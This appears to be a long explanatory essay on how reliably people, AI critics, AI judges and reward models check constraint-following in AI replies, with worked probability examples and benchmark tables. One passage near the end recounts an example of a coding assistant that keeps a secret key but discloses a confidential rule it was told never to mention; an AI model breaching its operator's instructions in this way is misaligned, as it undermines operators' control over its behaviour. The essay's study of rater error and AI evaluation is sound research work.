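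0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

So she judges single constraints well, but nearly half of her full verdicts contain a mistake. To get 94% of full verdicts right, she would have to judge 99% of single constraints correctly.

The result depends heavily on whether her mistakes are independent. If they all fell on the same few replies, perhaps because she was tired when she rated them, as many as 90% of the full verdicts could be right. If no two mistakes fell on the same reply, only 40% would be right.

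The kind of error she makes also matters. Suppose she accepts a reply only if she judges that it meets all six constraints, and she is as likely to imagine a violation as to miss one. She then rejects 47% of flawless replies. She accepts only about 6% of replies with one violation, because she would have to miss that violation (a 10% chance) and judge the other five constraints correctly (59%). A rater who never imagines violations but misses a quarter of the real ones accepts every flawless reply and a quarter of those with one violation. The second pattern seems more likely for someone who reads quickly.

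The same multiplication applies to the models that write the replies. In the main test by Xu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro met 87% of the individual constraints but met every constraint in only 53% of requests.

### When nobody asks the rater to check

Six verdicts at 90% accuracy would be a good result for someone who was asked only which reply is better. That question doesn't mention word limits or dates. To check them, the rater has to go back to the request, list its constraints, and compare each reply with the list. The museum's request takes ten checks for two replies and would take 45 for nine, the most that OpenAI's raters ranked at once for InstructGPT. The rater can also skip all the checks and give an answer that looks no different from one based on them.

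Suppose, then, that a rater compares two notices, one of which breaks a single constraint and is also the livelier of the two. She notices the violation 60% of the time, and whenever she does, she chooses the other notice. When she doesn't notice, she goes by style and picks the violating notice 70% of the time. The label then favours the correct notice in

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72

or 72% of cases. In the remaining 28%, the dataset records a preference for the notice that broke the rule.

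If she noticed only 29% of violations, the labels would be right only about half the time, and if she noticed fewer, most would be wrong. The calculation also assumes that a rater who notices a violation always prefers the other response. If a quarter of the raters who noticed the date still preferred the sock, the label would be right in only 57% of cases (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.3).

The percentages are assumptions, because no study described here measured how often raters notice a violation they weren't asked to look for. But it is realistic to assume a single violation for good models. In the test by Xu and colleagues, about 76% of Gemini 3 Pro's failed replies broke exactly one constraint, as did about 75% of GPT-5.4's. The weakest model's failed replies broke 2.9 constraints on average, which gives a rater more chances to notice a problem. Raters who compare replies from better models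 therefore have fewer mistakes to find, but each mistake is easier to overlook.

One result from ComplexBench may reflect the difference between checking and comparing. GPT-4 and some code answered the yes-or-no questions about each reply, and people gave the same answers to 88% of the questions. People also compared 500 pairs of replies for overall quality, with ties allowed. The totals from the automatic answers predicted only 61% of those comparisons. Part of the drop is unsurprising, since errors on single questions add up and a comparison has three possible outcomes. But people who compare overall quality may also weigh the constraints unequally, or respond to something that none of the questions covers. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations or show whether the people or the totals were closer to the truth.

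### What people achieved with a checklist

Wen, Niu and colleagues measured how well people check constraints when that is their task. They built IF-RewardBench to test AI judges and needed a human score for comparison. The benchmark contains 842 requests with an average of 5.4 constraints each and 6,011 replies from 16 models.

Most of the gold labels, the verdicts that a study treats as the truth, came from people. The researchers recruited 22 students and graduates, who had to pass an examination and complete a tutorial. For each reply, these annotators marked every constraint on a checklist as followed or not followed, with a short justification. Any omission counted as a violation. Two annotators judged each reply independently, and a third person, the inspector, re-examined every disagreement and about a third of the other replies. For the 218 requests from tests with their own checking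 programs, those programs supplied the labels.

#### Agreement between annotators

Before the inspector intervened, the two annotators gave the same verdict 92% of the time. That figure flatters them, because models meet most constraints. Two people who marked nearly everything as followed, without reading it, would also agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

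Kappa is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Here it was 0.67, which implies that chance would have produced about 76% agreement. The annotators' agreement was 16 percentage points higher than that, out of a possible 24.

Kappa rose to 0.87 when annotators later reviewed the verdicts, but they could see the earlier judgements and the reasons for them. The lower figure is therefore a better measure of how much two people agree when they judge separately.

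#### Accuracy

For the human score, a second team of annotators and inspectors, none of whom had worked on the gold labels, followed the same procedure. The researchers compared this team's verdicts with the gold labels using F1, a measure that combines two questions. For violations, precision is the share of reported violations that are real, and recall is the share of real violations that the team reports. F1 is their harmonic mean:

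F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only if both are high, so nobody can get a good score by reporting everything or almost nothing.

The team scored 0.923 on constraints that the replies had met and 0.744 on constraints that they had violated. To see how such scores arise, suppose a checker reviews 100 constraints, of which 25 are violated, roughly the proportion in the benchmark. She reports 25 violations and is right about 19, so she has missed six real violations and wrongly reported six others. Her precision and recall for violations are both 19/25, which gives an F1 of 0.76. For the constraints that were met, both are 69/75, which gives an F1 of 0.92. The same twelve mistakes lower the score for violations more because there are fewer violations than met constraints.

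The example is only approximate, because the benchmark averages its scores over requests and F1 alone doesn't show how many errors were missed violations and how many were false alarms. If it is about right, a trained team with a checklist missed about one violation in four and judged about 88% of single constraints correctly, close to the 90% in the first calculation. With 5.4 constraints per request, and if errors are independent, about half of the replies would receive at least one wrong verdict.

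People were worse at detecting violations when the constraints could come from earlier turns of a conversation, with an F1 of 0.710 compared with 0.782 for single requests.

#### Ranking replies

The researchers also tested whether these verdicts put replies in the right order. They counted one reply as better than another only if it met every constraint that the other met, and at least one more. They measured this with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order, 0 if the order is no better than chance and −1 if every pair is reversed. The people scored 0.755, which would mean that about 88% of pairs were in the right order if there were no ties.

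| Who judged the replies | Checklist | F1, constraints met | F1, constraints violated | Ranking correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Yes | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (best AI judge) | Yes | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | – | – | 0.513 |
| Best dedicated reward model | No | – | – | 0.133 |

None of this measures how well a lone rater chooses between two replies, with no checklist and no inspector to go over her work. The benchmark also leaves out many comparisons that she would be likely to get wrong. All the replies to a request came from the same model, to keep their style similar. The researchers then discarded pairs that differed greatly in style or writing quality, as well as pairs in which the reply that broke more constraints was better written. They kept 71.2% of the pairs, and would have discarded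 a pair like the sock notice and the plain notice.

The score may also understate how well the second team did. Where its verdicts differed from the gold labels, the labels may have been wrong, or the constraint may have allowed two readings. For example, two people can disagree about whether a text is in the style of magical realism without either overlooking anything.

#### AI judges and reward models

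The AI judges in the table are models from 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap with people. The 2025 models did better on numbers and format than on style or on keeping to a role or situation, where the gap was widest. They did worse when requests contained more constraints and when the replies came from stronger models.

A checklist helped the AI judges. Without one, GLM-4.6's ranking correlation fell from 0.422 to 0.270, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.572 to 0.513. The researchers suggest that the models had trouble identifying the constraints in a complex request. A human rater who is asked only which reply is better also has to identify the constraints, but the result for models doesn't establish how much this extra work matters for people.

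The best dedicated reward model scored 0.133, which would mean putting about 57% of pairs in the right order if there were no ties. Reward models usually learn from preference data, so one would expect low scores if that data contained little information about constraints. The lack of a checklist can't fully explain the scores, since the better general models managed without one. But the replies were also deliberately similar in style, so whatever the reward models had learned about style was of little use. People scored 0.755 with a checklist and weren't scored without one, so comparing their score with the best reward model's isn't fair.

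The judges also differed less in practice than the correlations suggest. The researchers had each judge pick the best of eight replies to each of 300 new requests. GPT-5-mini's picks met 85.7% of their constraints, compared with 79.8% for the weakest reward model in this test.

### Where people check well

Other studies report that people checked constraints much more reliably. Xu and colleagues trained three undergraduates and gave them a codebook that defined each type of constraint, with examples on both sides of difficult boundaries. The students independently judged 630 constraints, one at a time, and all three gave the same verdict on 96.2% of them. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two people, was 0.93.

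The 0.93 figure measures agreement rather than accuracy. The researchers later rechecked decisions about countable limits and output language, and the paper doesn't make clear whether 0.93 was calculated before or after that check. Still, it is far above the 0.67 from IF-RewardBench. The codebook may explain part of the difference, because people have less to disagree about when they know exactly what counts as "neutral tone". The two studies also used different requests, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the codebook.

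Bonás and colleagues come closer to measuring accuracy, because every constraint in their benchmark has a code checker, a program that tests whether a reply meets it. One person judged a single constraint in each of 100 replies without seeing the program's verdict. The person and the program agreed on 92 replies, including all 53 that the program had passed. In the other eight, the program reported a violation and the person didn't. By the paper's account, the person made no mistakes and the program was wrong all eight times, in five cases because it had required more bullet points than the request did.

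Only one person did the checking, and the paper doesn't say whether they counted words by hand or with software. The task was also simple, with one named constraint and one reply to check at a time. But some of the constraints were harder, such as word counts, acrostics and limits on word endings, which a casual reader would get wrong.

### Does "cannot verify" fit the evidence?

People can verify complex constraints, but they often err unless someone breaks the task down for them. They checked constraints with high agreement in one study and apparently without error in another, and in IF-RewardBench they did better than every AI judge. These results contradict a strong version of the argument against preference ratings, which holds that people cannot verify such constraints.

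Even that wording slightly overstates how much a checklist helps. The team in IF-RewardBench had one, and its F1 on violations was still only 0.744. None of these studies had people check the same replies with and without a checklist, so the word "unless" is based on comparisons between different studies and on the results for AI judges. A rater with a checklist knows what to look for, but she must still search for the year of the *Mona Lisa*, watch the video of the plant, and count how often each word appears.

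## Do expertise, checklists or AI help make checking reliable?

The people who checked replies for IF-RewardBench had training and a checklist, but they still missed about one violation in four. A developer who needs better labels can hire people with more expertise, give them more time, write clearer instructions, show them an AI model's criticism of the reply, or replace them with an AI judge.

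### Experienced programmers and planted bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI had programmers review Python code written by ChatGPT. The reviewers were contractors from the same pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they declined 4% of tasks. The median review took about fifty minutes, whereas people in the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues had ten minutes to judge a program.

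The researchers needed to know what the reviewers should find, so they paid contractors to add subtle bugs to programs ChatGPT had written. The contractors then described each bug as if they had caught it in a colleague's code. They also had access to an AI critic, a language model that comments on flaws in another model's output, and were asked to make sure it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this requirement, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the researchers to find.

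Both people and two models reviewed the programs. One model was ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt, and the other was CriticGPT, which OpenAI had trained to write such reviews. Contractors who could see the description of the planted bug then judged whether each review mentioned it. Both models caught substantially more of the bugs than the human reviewers.

The comparison seems fair to the human reviewers. CriticGPT had an advantage because it had trained on the same kind of planted bugs, but ChatGPT had no such training and also did better than the reviewers. Contractors also tried to plant bugs that a model would sometimes miss, which made the test harder for the models.

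McAleese and colleagues read the human reviews closely and give three reasons for the gap, in order of importance. People made fewer comments per review than the models did. They sometimes lacked specific knowledge, for example of a particular Python library. And some of the planted bugs were hard to spot.

The most important reason for the gap is that reviewers make too few claims, not that they lack skill. The researchers found that the chance of catching a bug rises with the number of claims a review makes, so a reviewer who stops after two comments will miss bugs she might have found by continuing. Asking the same people for longer reviews might narrow the gap, but they would probably also raise more false alarms.

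Planted bugs aren't typical of the mistakes that models make. They were more severe, and harder for people to catch, than bugs that contractors had found in ordinary ChatGPT replies. But the ordinary bugs were bound to be easier, since somebody had already found each of them. Nobody knows how many others the contractors missed, or how hard those were to catch. The researchers also think that some people could surely outperform the models. They tested the experienced contractors who were producing OpenAI's training data at the time, whose errors end up in the labels.

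### What AI critiques add, and what they invent

McAleese and colleagues also had contractors review code with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. These reviews were substantially more comprehensive than those people wrote alone, but no more comprehensive than the model's own. The contractors often left the model's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added new ones.

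Reviewers had good reason to delete some of the models' comments, because the models reported bugs that didn't exist. ChatGPT's reviews contained the most false problems and trivial complaints, followed by CriticGPT's, then those by people working with CriticGPT. People working alone produced the fewest, far fewer than either model.

In one published example, CriticGPT reviewed a program that was supposed to open files only if they were inside a folder called /safedir. The program checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir", so a file in a neighbouring folder called /safedir2 would also pass. CriticGPT caught this subtle flaw, but it also overstated several lesser issues, such as the program's opening files for reading only.

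Getting models to catch more real bugs without inventing more is hard. Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, since a longer list of complaints is more likely to include any particular bug. The researchers developed a search method that lets a developer choose how long critiques are, but they don't know which balance between real and invented bugs would produce the best training data. An invented bug wastes the rater's time if she investigates it, and leads her to mark down a good program if she believes it.

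Contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs. That figure is itself a preference rating, and the researchers warn that style affects such ratings. Contractors often disagreed about which of two reviews was better, but agreed more when they had a description of a specific bug to look for. The number of planted bugs caught is therefore better evidence than the preferences.

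#### Errors in "flawless" data

The researchers then ran CriticGPT on replies that a contractor had rated "flawless" in a large part of ChatGPT's training data. Most of these replies did not involve code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the reply alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second contractors who worked without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" replies.

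The 24% applies only to replies that the critic had flagged, whereas the 6% seems to apply to "flawless" replies in general, so the two figures don't show that critiques made people four times as good at finding errors. If the critic was good at picking out replies likely to contain errors, the 24% figure would be higher even if contractors ignored the critiques. Some contractors may also have accepted criticism that was wrong.

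Even so, the 6% is informative because it doesn't depend on AI help. About one in seventeen replies that one contractor considered flawless were judged by another to have serious problems. The 24% also means that in 76% of the cases the critic flagged, the contractor didn't confirm a problem that serious.

### Were the extra flaws real?

People who see a list of possible flaws will probably report more flaws, whether or not the flaws are real. An earlier OpenAI experiment, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), included a check for this. Participants criticised short summaries of one aspect of a longer text, such as the setting of a story. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques written by a model and could adopt any of them with a click.

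People working alone found something to criticise in 54% of the model's summaries. When given critiques, they found something in 78%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were omissions, but people also reported more of the serious ones.

For the check, the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect. Each writer knew the intended flaw, recorded whether others had found it, and judged whether their other criticisms were valid.

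| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| How often people found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that the writer considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

With the model's help, people found more of the known flaws and the proportion of valid criticisms hardly changed, so they weren't just accepting whatever the model suggested. But because they made more criticisms overall, they also made more invalid ones. That works out to about 0.23 invalid criticisms per summary without help (0.62 / 0.73 − 0.62) and 0.39 with it. If a developer used these criticisms to lower scores, help would catch more bad summaries but also penalise more good points.

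The check covers only the misleading summaries written by people, so it doesn't show how many of the additional flaws in the model's summaries were real. It also relies on the writer's opinion for every criticism except the intended one.

Saunders and colleagues set no time limit and told people to take long enough to find every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. People working alone still missed the intended flaw in nearly three out of four misleading summaries, and those who had the model's help missed it more than half the time.

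#### A test with an answer key

McAleese and colleagues ran an experiment closer to an ordinary preference rating. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, and couldn't run the code. Each pair had an objective answer, because one solution passed a set of automatic tests and the other failed. AI critiques of both solutions didn't significantly improve the contractors' accuracy.

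The researchers suspect the test put the critic at a disadvantage. To find problems hard enough for people, they had to generate many solutions to each one, but the critic, an early version, could review each solution only once. It usually missed the bug and so gave the contractor no useful information. A stronger model might do better today.

A plausible explanation for both the successes and the failure is that a critique is most useful when a flaw is hard to find but easy to confirm. If the critique is that the museum's notice has a date in its last line, the rater can confirm this in a second. If it is that a sorting routine fails on some unusual input, she may need an hour to check. And if the model can't find the flaw either, she still has to find it herself.

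### What clearer instructions change

Raters may also notice the same problem but disagree about whether it is important. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) reports this disagreement among experts who judged replies to questions about images. The experts were recruited at $250 an hour and three of them judged each reply, but they often disagreed in the pilot rounds.

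Some annotators had raised problems that nobody could settle. For instance, one questioned whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil, which the picture didn't make clear. Others were given replies such as "this is a photo of a person", which contain nothing false but are useless as a detailed caption. The researchers rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and major omissions, and explained what these meant for images, reasoning and factual knowledge.

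Unanimous agreement on whether a reply was correct then rose from 0.61 to 0.75. For comparisons of two replies, the rate of no disagreement among annotators rose from 0.63 to 0.75.

A simple model gives a sense of how large this improvement is. Suppose each annotator gives the group's standard verdict with probability q, and that departures from it are independent. The probability that all three agree is

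q³ + (1 − q)³

An agreement rate of 0.61 corresponds to a q of about 0.85, and a rate of 0.75 to a q of about 0.91. On these assumptions, the new instructions reduced individual departures from about 15% to 9%. With a majority vote of three, the departure rate would have been about 6% before the new instructions and 2% after.

The "standard verdict" in this calculation may be wrong, since annotators can share a mistake. Telling annotators to concentrate on major errors can also raise agreement, because it removes the difficult cases. That makes sense for a caption, but not for a request with strict requirements. An annotator who looks only for major errors might overlook a detail as small as "Saturday 14 June" in a 112-word notice.

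The same project also offers evidence that experts can find flaws that checking against an answer key misses. For exam and maths questions, Yasunaga and colleagues selected replies whose final answer matched the key, then asked experts to check the reasoning. The team discarded about 40% of these examples because the experts found flaws. Nobody independently checked the experts' verdicts, so the true share of flawed reasoning may be higher or lower.

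### Better checking or deference?

The models that helped people in 2022 and 2024 were much weaker than current ones. Stronger models should help more, but they may also be more persuasive when they are wrong. A more recent experiment lets us examine both effects, but not fully separate them.

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that operate a web browser by clicking and typing. To decide whether such a system has completed its task, a person has to compare a long series of screenshots with its final answer. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, built an AI judge to do this. The judge writes a checklist from the task alone, before it receives any record of what the system did. It then selects the most relevant screenshots for each item and scores the attempt.

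Two annotators judged each of 106 attempts, after practising on ten with known verdicts. They first worked with the AI's checklist but without seeing its assessment. Then they read the AI's verdict and scores and said whether they agreed.

The annotators changed 34 (16.6%) of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded. They changed 31 from success to failure and two from failure to success, all to match the AI's verdict. The one remaining change went against the AI. Agreement between the annotators and the AI, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.39 to 0.63.

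The direction of these changes is weak evidence of why the annotators made them. Annotators who already agree with the AI have no reason to change their verdicts, so almost every change will be towards the AI's view, whether the annotator who made it carefully rechecked the screenshots or assumed that the AI knew better.

#### Reasons to think they checked

One annotator described several cases in detail, including two with mistakes that anyone can verify by looking. In one, the system had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met certain conditions. The annotator trusted the result because the system had applied the right filters, but the AI judge flagged a cheaper car still visible in the listings. In the other, the system found the names of some neighbourhood maps but never gave them to the user.

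A third case is less clear. The system had listed services at several UPS locations, and they sounded like services that UPS normally offers. After reading the AI's reasoning, the annotator looked again and realised that the screenshots didn't show any of them. She had adopted a stricter rule, that a claim needs support in the screenshots. The services may well exist, so the statement she first accepted wasn't necessarily false. Her change of mind looks more like the effect of clearer instructions than the discovery of an error.

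The annotators' combined verdict differed from the AI's on about 21% of the attempts before they read its assessment and about 9% afterward, so they did not defer to it completely.

#### Reasons for caution

After reading the AI's assessment, the annotators agreed with it more often, but they agreed with each other only slightly more. They gave the same verdict 79.6% of the time before reading it and 82.5% afterwards. Kappa between them fell slightly, from 0.57 to 0.53, because failure verdicts had become more common, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 53% to about 63%. Their agreement should have increased more clearly if the AI had helped both of them recognise the truth, but also if both had deferred to it, so this result doesn't favour either explanation. Perhaps often only one of the two changed her mind about an attempt that both had passed.

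The timing of the labels also affects the study's main claim. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. For these 106 attempts, they base this on labels that the annotators gave after seeing the judge's verdict, and report an average kappa of 0.58 over three runs. With the labels that the annotators gave before seeing the verdict, kappa was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between two people.

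Neither figure cleanly measures the judge's accuracy. The 0.39 is too low if people missed real failures at first, and the 0.58 is too high if they were too ready to believe the AI. In-house experts labelled another 140 attempts. On these, kappa was 0.64, and the judge accepted only 1% of the attempts the experts considered failures. But the researchers had used those attempts to develop the judge, so it may do better on them than on new ones.

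The study lacks two features that would help distinguish checking from deference. Independent experts could establish a gold label for each attempt to show how many changes were corrections. Researchers could also show annotators some deliberately wrong AI verdicts and count how often the annotators accepted them.

When raters work separately, many of their mistakes cancel out, as they do in vote rankings. If they all defer to critiques from the same model, they may all make the same mistake. McAleese and colleagues warn that their own critic models may remove some human biases but add consistent new ones. A rater who always defers also uses a person's time to produce the same labels an AI judge would.

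### AI judges working alone

If people tend to end up agreeing with the AI, whether a developer still needs them depends on how accurate AI judges are by themselves. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure that accuracy one requirement at a time.

#### Short replies with several constraints

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on 141 requests with 653 constraints in total. A small language model wrote the replies, because stronger models would have made too few mistakes. People labelled each constraint "yes" if the reply met it, "no" if it didn't, and "partial" if the reply met only part of it. One request was for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". Both sentences in the reply were grammatical, but the second contained "near", "lone" and "tree".

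Lee and colleagues tested 11 combinations of models and settings as judges. The judges' verdicts matched the human labels for between 77% and 86% of constraints. People had labelled 555 of the 653 constraints "yes", meaning the reply met them, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 85%. Eight of the 11 combinations scored lower than that.

The judges did, however, score higher on macro-F1 than the program that always says "yes". Macro-F1 calculates F1 separately for "yes", "no" and "partial" and averages the results, so the rare labels count as much as the common one. The program would score about 0.31, while the judges scored between 0.44 and 0.64, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest.

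| Judge | Share of correct verdicts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 0.858 | 0.598 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without reasoning | 0.855 | 0.518 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 0.828 | 0.637 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.770 | 0.441 |
| Always "yes" (calculated) | 0.850 | 0.306 |

The judges did best on constraints that the reply had met, worse on those it had violated, and worst on those it had partly met, which they labelled "yes" more often than "partial". If a reply has to meet every constraint in full, such a judge will pass replies that should fail. The AI judges in IF-RewardBench also had difficulty with violations.

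Lee and colleagues also asked each judge the same question five times, with some randomness in how it produced its answers. Among the commercial models, the verdict changed at least once on 3% to 15% of constraints, compared with 24% and 35% for the two small open models. Even without the randomness, changing the layout of the question or the order of the constraints altered some verdicts.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most consistent judge in the repeated tests when it answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, it became more accurate on both measures, but its verdict changed on 14% of constraints, up from 3%. A developer can reduce random variation by asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict, but that won't help if the judge consistently mistakes partial compliance for full compliance.

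#### Long reports and coding sessions

Longer outputs are harder for people to check, so reliable AI judges would be especially valuable for checking them. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models as judges on 2,458 checklist items. For each item, the model judged whether an output met a single requirement. Most items were about research reports, which averaged about 7,100 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the rest were about complete records of AI coding sessions, which averaged about 49,400.

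The researchers used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met requirements that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet requirements that it marks as unmet. A judge that always answers "yes" scores 50%, however many requirements the outputs meet.

| | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI judge | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| Human reference | 94.5 | 90.5 |
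| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The best judges came close to the human scores, but those scores depend on how the final labels were chosen. Two groups of people labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. Peng and colleagues then reviewed the disagreements and settled on final labels, which they used to score both people and models. Where the two groups agreed, their answer became the final label, so any mistake they shared counted as correct.

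This almost fixes the result in advance. On the 9.6% of items where the groups disagreed, one group was right and the other wrong by definition. Their average accuracy therefore had to be

90.4% + 9.6% / 2 = 95.2%

no matter how many mistakes they shared. Balanced accuracy weights the items differently, but the same advantage applies if the human reference is an average over the two groups. A model had no such advantage. If it correctly contradicted both groups, the benchmark would mark it wrong. The AI judges may therefore have been somewhat better relative to people than the table suggests.

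However, Peng and colleagues left some of the hardest judgements out of the benchmark. They removed items that depended on personal preference, relied on missing information, or combined several independent conditions. They discarded about 6% of the original items as ambiguous or impossible to verify. A developer's own checklist may contain many such items if nobody has edited it as carefully.

In the paper's introductory example, which is based on a real case, a user asks a coding assistant to paste a secret key. The assistant has confidential instructions never to reveal such keys and never to mention the rule. It refuses, but explains that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The judge was asked whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its instructions, and answered "yes" because the assistant had kept the key secret. The refusal was right, but the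 explanation broke the instruction not to mention the rule. A human rater who was pleased with the refusal could easily make the same mistake.

If a judge's errors were independent, a judge that was right on 94.7% of items would get all ten items on a checklist right only about 58% of the time. At 89.4% accuracy per item, that would fall to about 33%. Judging several items in one request saves money but lowers accuracy. Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements raises accuracy, but each additional vote helps less.

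A judge's performance on one kind of work is a poor guide to its performance on another. Qwen3.5-27B was within five points of the best judge on research reports but more than fifteen points behind the best on coding sessions. GPT-5.4 was the best judge of coding sessions, but four models did better on research reports. Even within the coding sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 on items about planning and only 72.1 on items about tool use.

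A developer who wants to rely on an AI judge therefore has to test it on her own kind of task, using labels she can trust. To choose annotators, Peng and colleagues tested several professional teams, kept the most accurate, and trained them further. Labelling the 2,458 items took about 500 hours of skilled work, or roughly 12 minutes per item.

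## What happens to a model trained on ratings that miss errors?

One wrong rating does little harm, because developers train a reward model on many thousands of ratings and errors largely cancel out unless they have a common cause. If raters keep favouring one kind of reply by mistake, the reward model scores that kind higher, and reinforcement learning makes the language model produce more of it.

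### Random and systematic error

Suppose many raters compare the museum's two notices, and 70% choose the plain one, which is correct. The Bradley–Terry formula fits their choices best when the plain notice's score exceeds the other by the logarithm of the odds:

ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

Three raters in ten were wrong, but the reward still favours the correct notice. Now suppose the date is so easy to miss, and the sock so charming, that only 40% choose the plain notice. The gap becomes

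ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41

and the reward favours the notice that breaks the rule.

More ratings make either result more certain. The standard error of the second gap is about 0.20 with 100 raters, which leaves some doubt about its sign, and 0.02 with 10,000. The same is true of majority votes. If each rater has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 25 raters picks the correct notice about 15% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time, because the right answer is less likely to win by luck when there are more raters.

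Random errors don't have this effect. Suppose careful raters would choose the correct reply 90% of the time, but a faulty form reverses one label in five at random. The correct reply's share falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. The signal is weaker but still has the right sign, and would keep it until the form reversed half the labels.

Developers usually collect a single rating for each of many pairs of replies, and the reward model learns which features the winners share. It can therefore learn a systematic rating error even if no question is repeated. If raters overlook mistakes in confident replies about kettles, painters and tax, the reward model learns to favor confidence. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies this argument to biases caused by raters' state while they work. Such a bias shifts ratings in one direction on a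 certain class of requests, so the reward model is likely to learn it, and a larger dataset doesn't reliably prevent this.

#### Correcting for noise

Developers can correct for random errors if they know how common these are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If ε is the share of reversed labels and L is the usual penalty, the corrected penalty is

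[(1 − ε) × L(chosen, rejected) − ε × L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

When ε = 0, this is ordinary DPO. When ε = 0.5, the labels are random and contain nothing to learn, so the denominator is zero.

The formula assumes that every label is equally likely to be reversed, and it can increase the error when this is false. It replaces the observed share p with (p − ε) / (1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.2, an observed 70% for the correct reply improves to 83%. But an observed 40% falls to 33%, because the formula treats the raters who noticed the date as part of the noise, and the gap in favour of the wrong reply grows from 0.41 to 0.69.

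### How reward models cope with noisy labels

Experiments confirm that reward models tolerate a lot of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on a public dataset with some of the labels replaced by random ones, then tested them on RewardBench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two replies. Accuracy was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half of them random, and 53.2%, close to guessing, with all of them random.

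Accuracy on safety questions fell little even under heavy noise, but accuracy on reasoning and difficult chat questions fell more. Random errors may therefore do the most damage where correctness is hardest to judge, even though they don't consistently favor one kind of answer.

The share of labels that are wrong in practice is uncertain. The guide puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used public collection of human comparisons, are noisy. HH-RLHF's conversations have no answer key, so a "noisy" label may be a mistake or a minority taste.

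An experiment in *RLTHF* (2025) suggests that rating errors reduce how much a model gains from training. The researchers used a model to find human labels that looked wrong, reversed 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in a set of summary comparisons, and ran DPO on both the original and the altered labels. Both improved on the starting model, but the altered labels led to larger gains, and the researchers conclude that they had corrected more labels than they had spoiled. However, they measured the gains by how often the trained model's replies won comparisons, so the result could partly reflect a taste shared by whoever judged the replies and the model that chose which labels to reverse.

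### How often reward models choose the correct reply

Developers can test a reward model directly by giving it replies whose correctness they already know. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides 1,865 requests for this purpose. In most of the test, the model has to pick the one correct reply out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

The researchers labelled the replies by checking them, not by asking anyone which they preferred. For factual questions, two language models judged each reply separately, and the researchers kept a label only when both agreed. For instructions such as answering without the letter "u", a program checked each reply. The researchers verified every maths example by hand.

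| Model | Facts | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B), highest average score | 84.6% | 66.3% | 77.6% | 96.7% |
| INF-ORM (Llama 3.1 70B) | 74.1% | 41.9% | 69.9% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as an AI judge | 75.5% | 61.9% | 89.8% | 88.1% |
| Claude Opus 4, as an AI judge | 82.7% | 41.9% | 74.9% | 89.5% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

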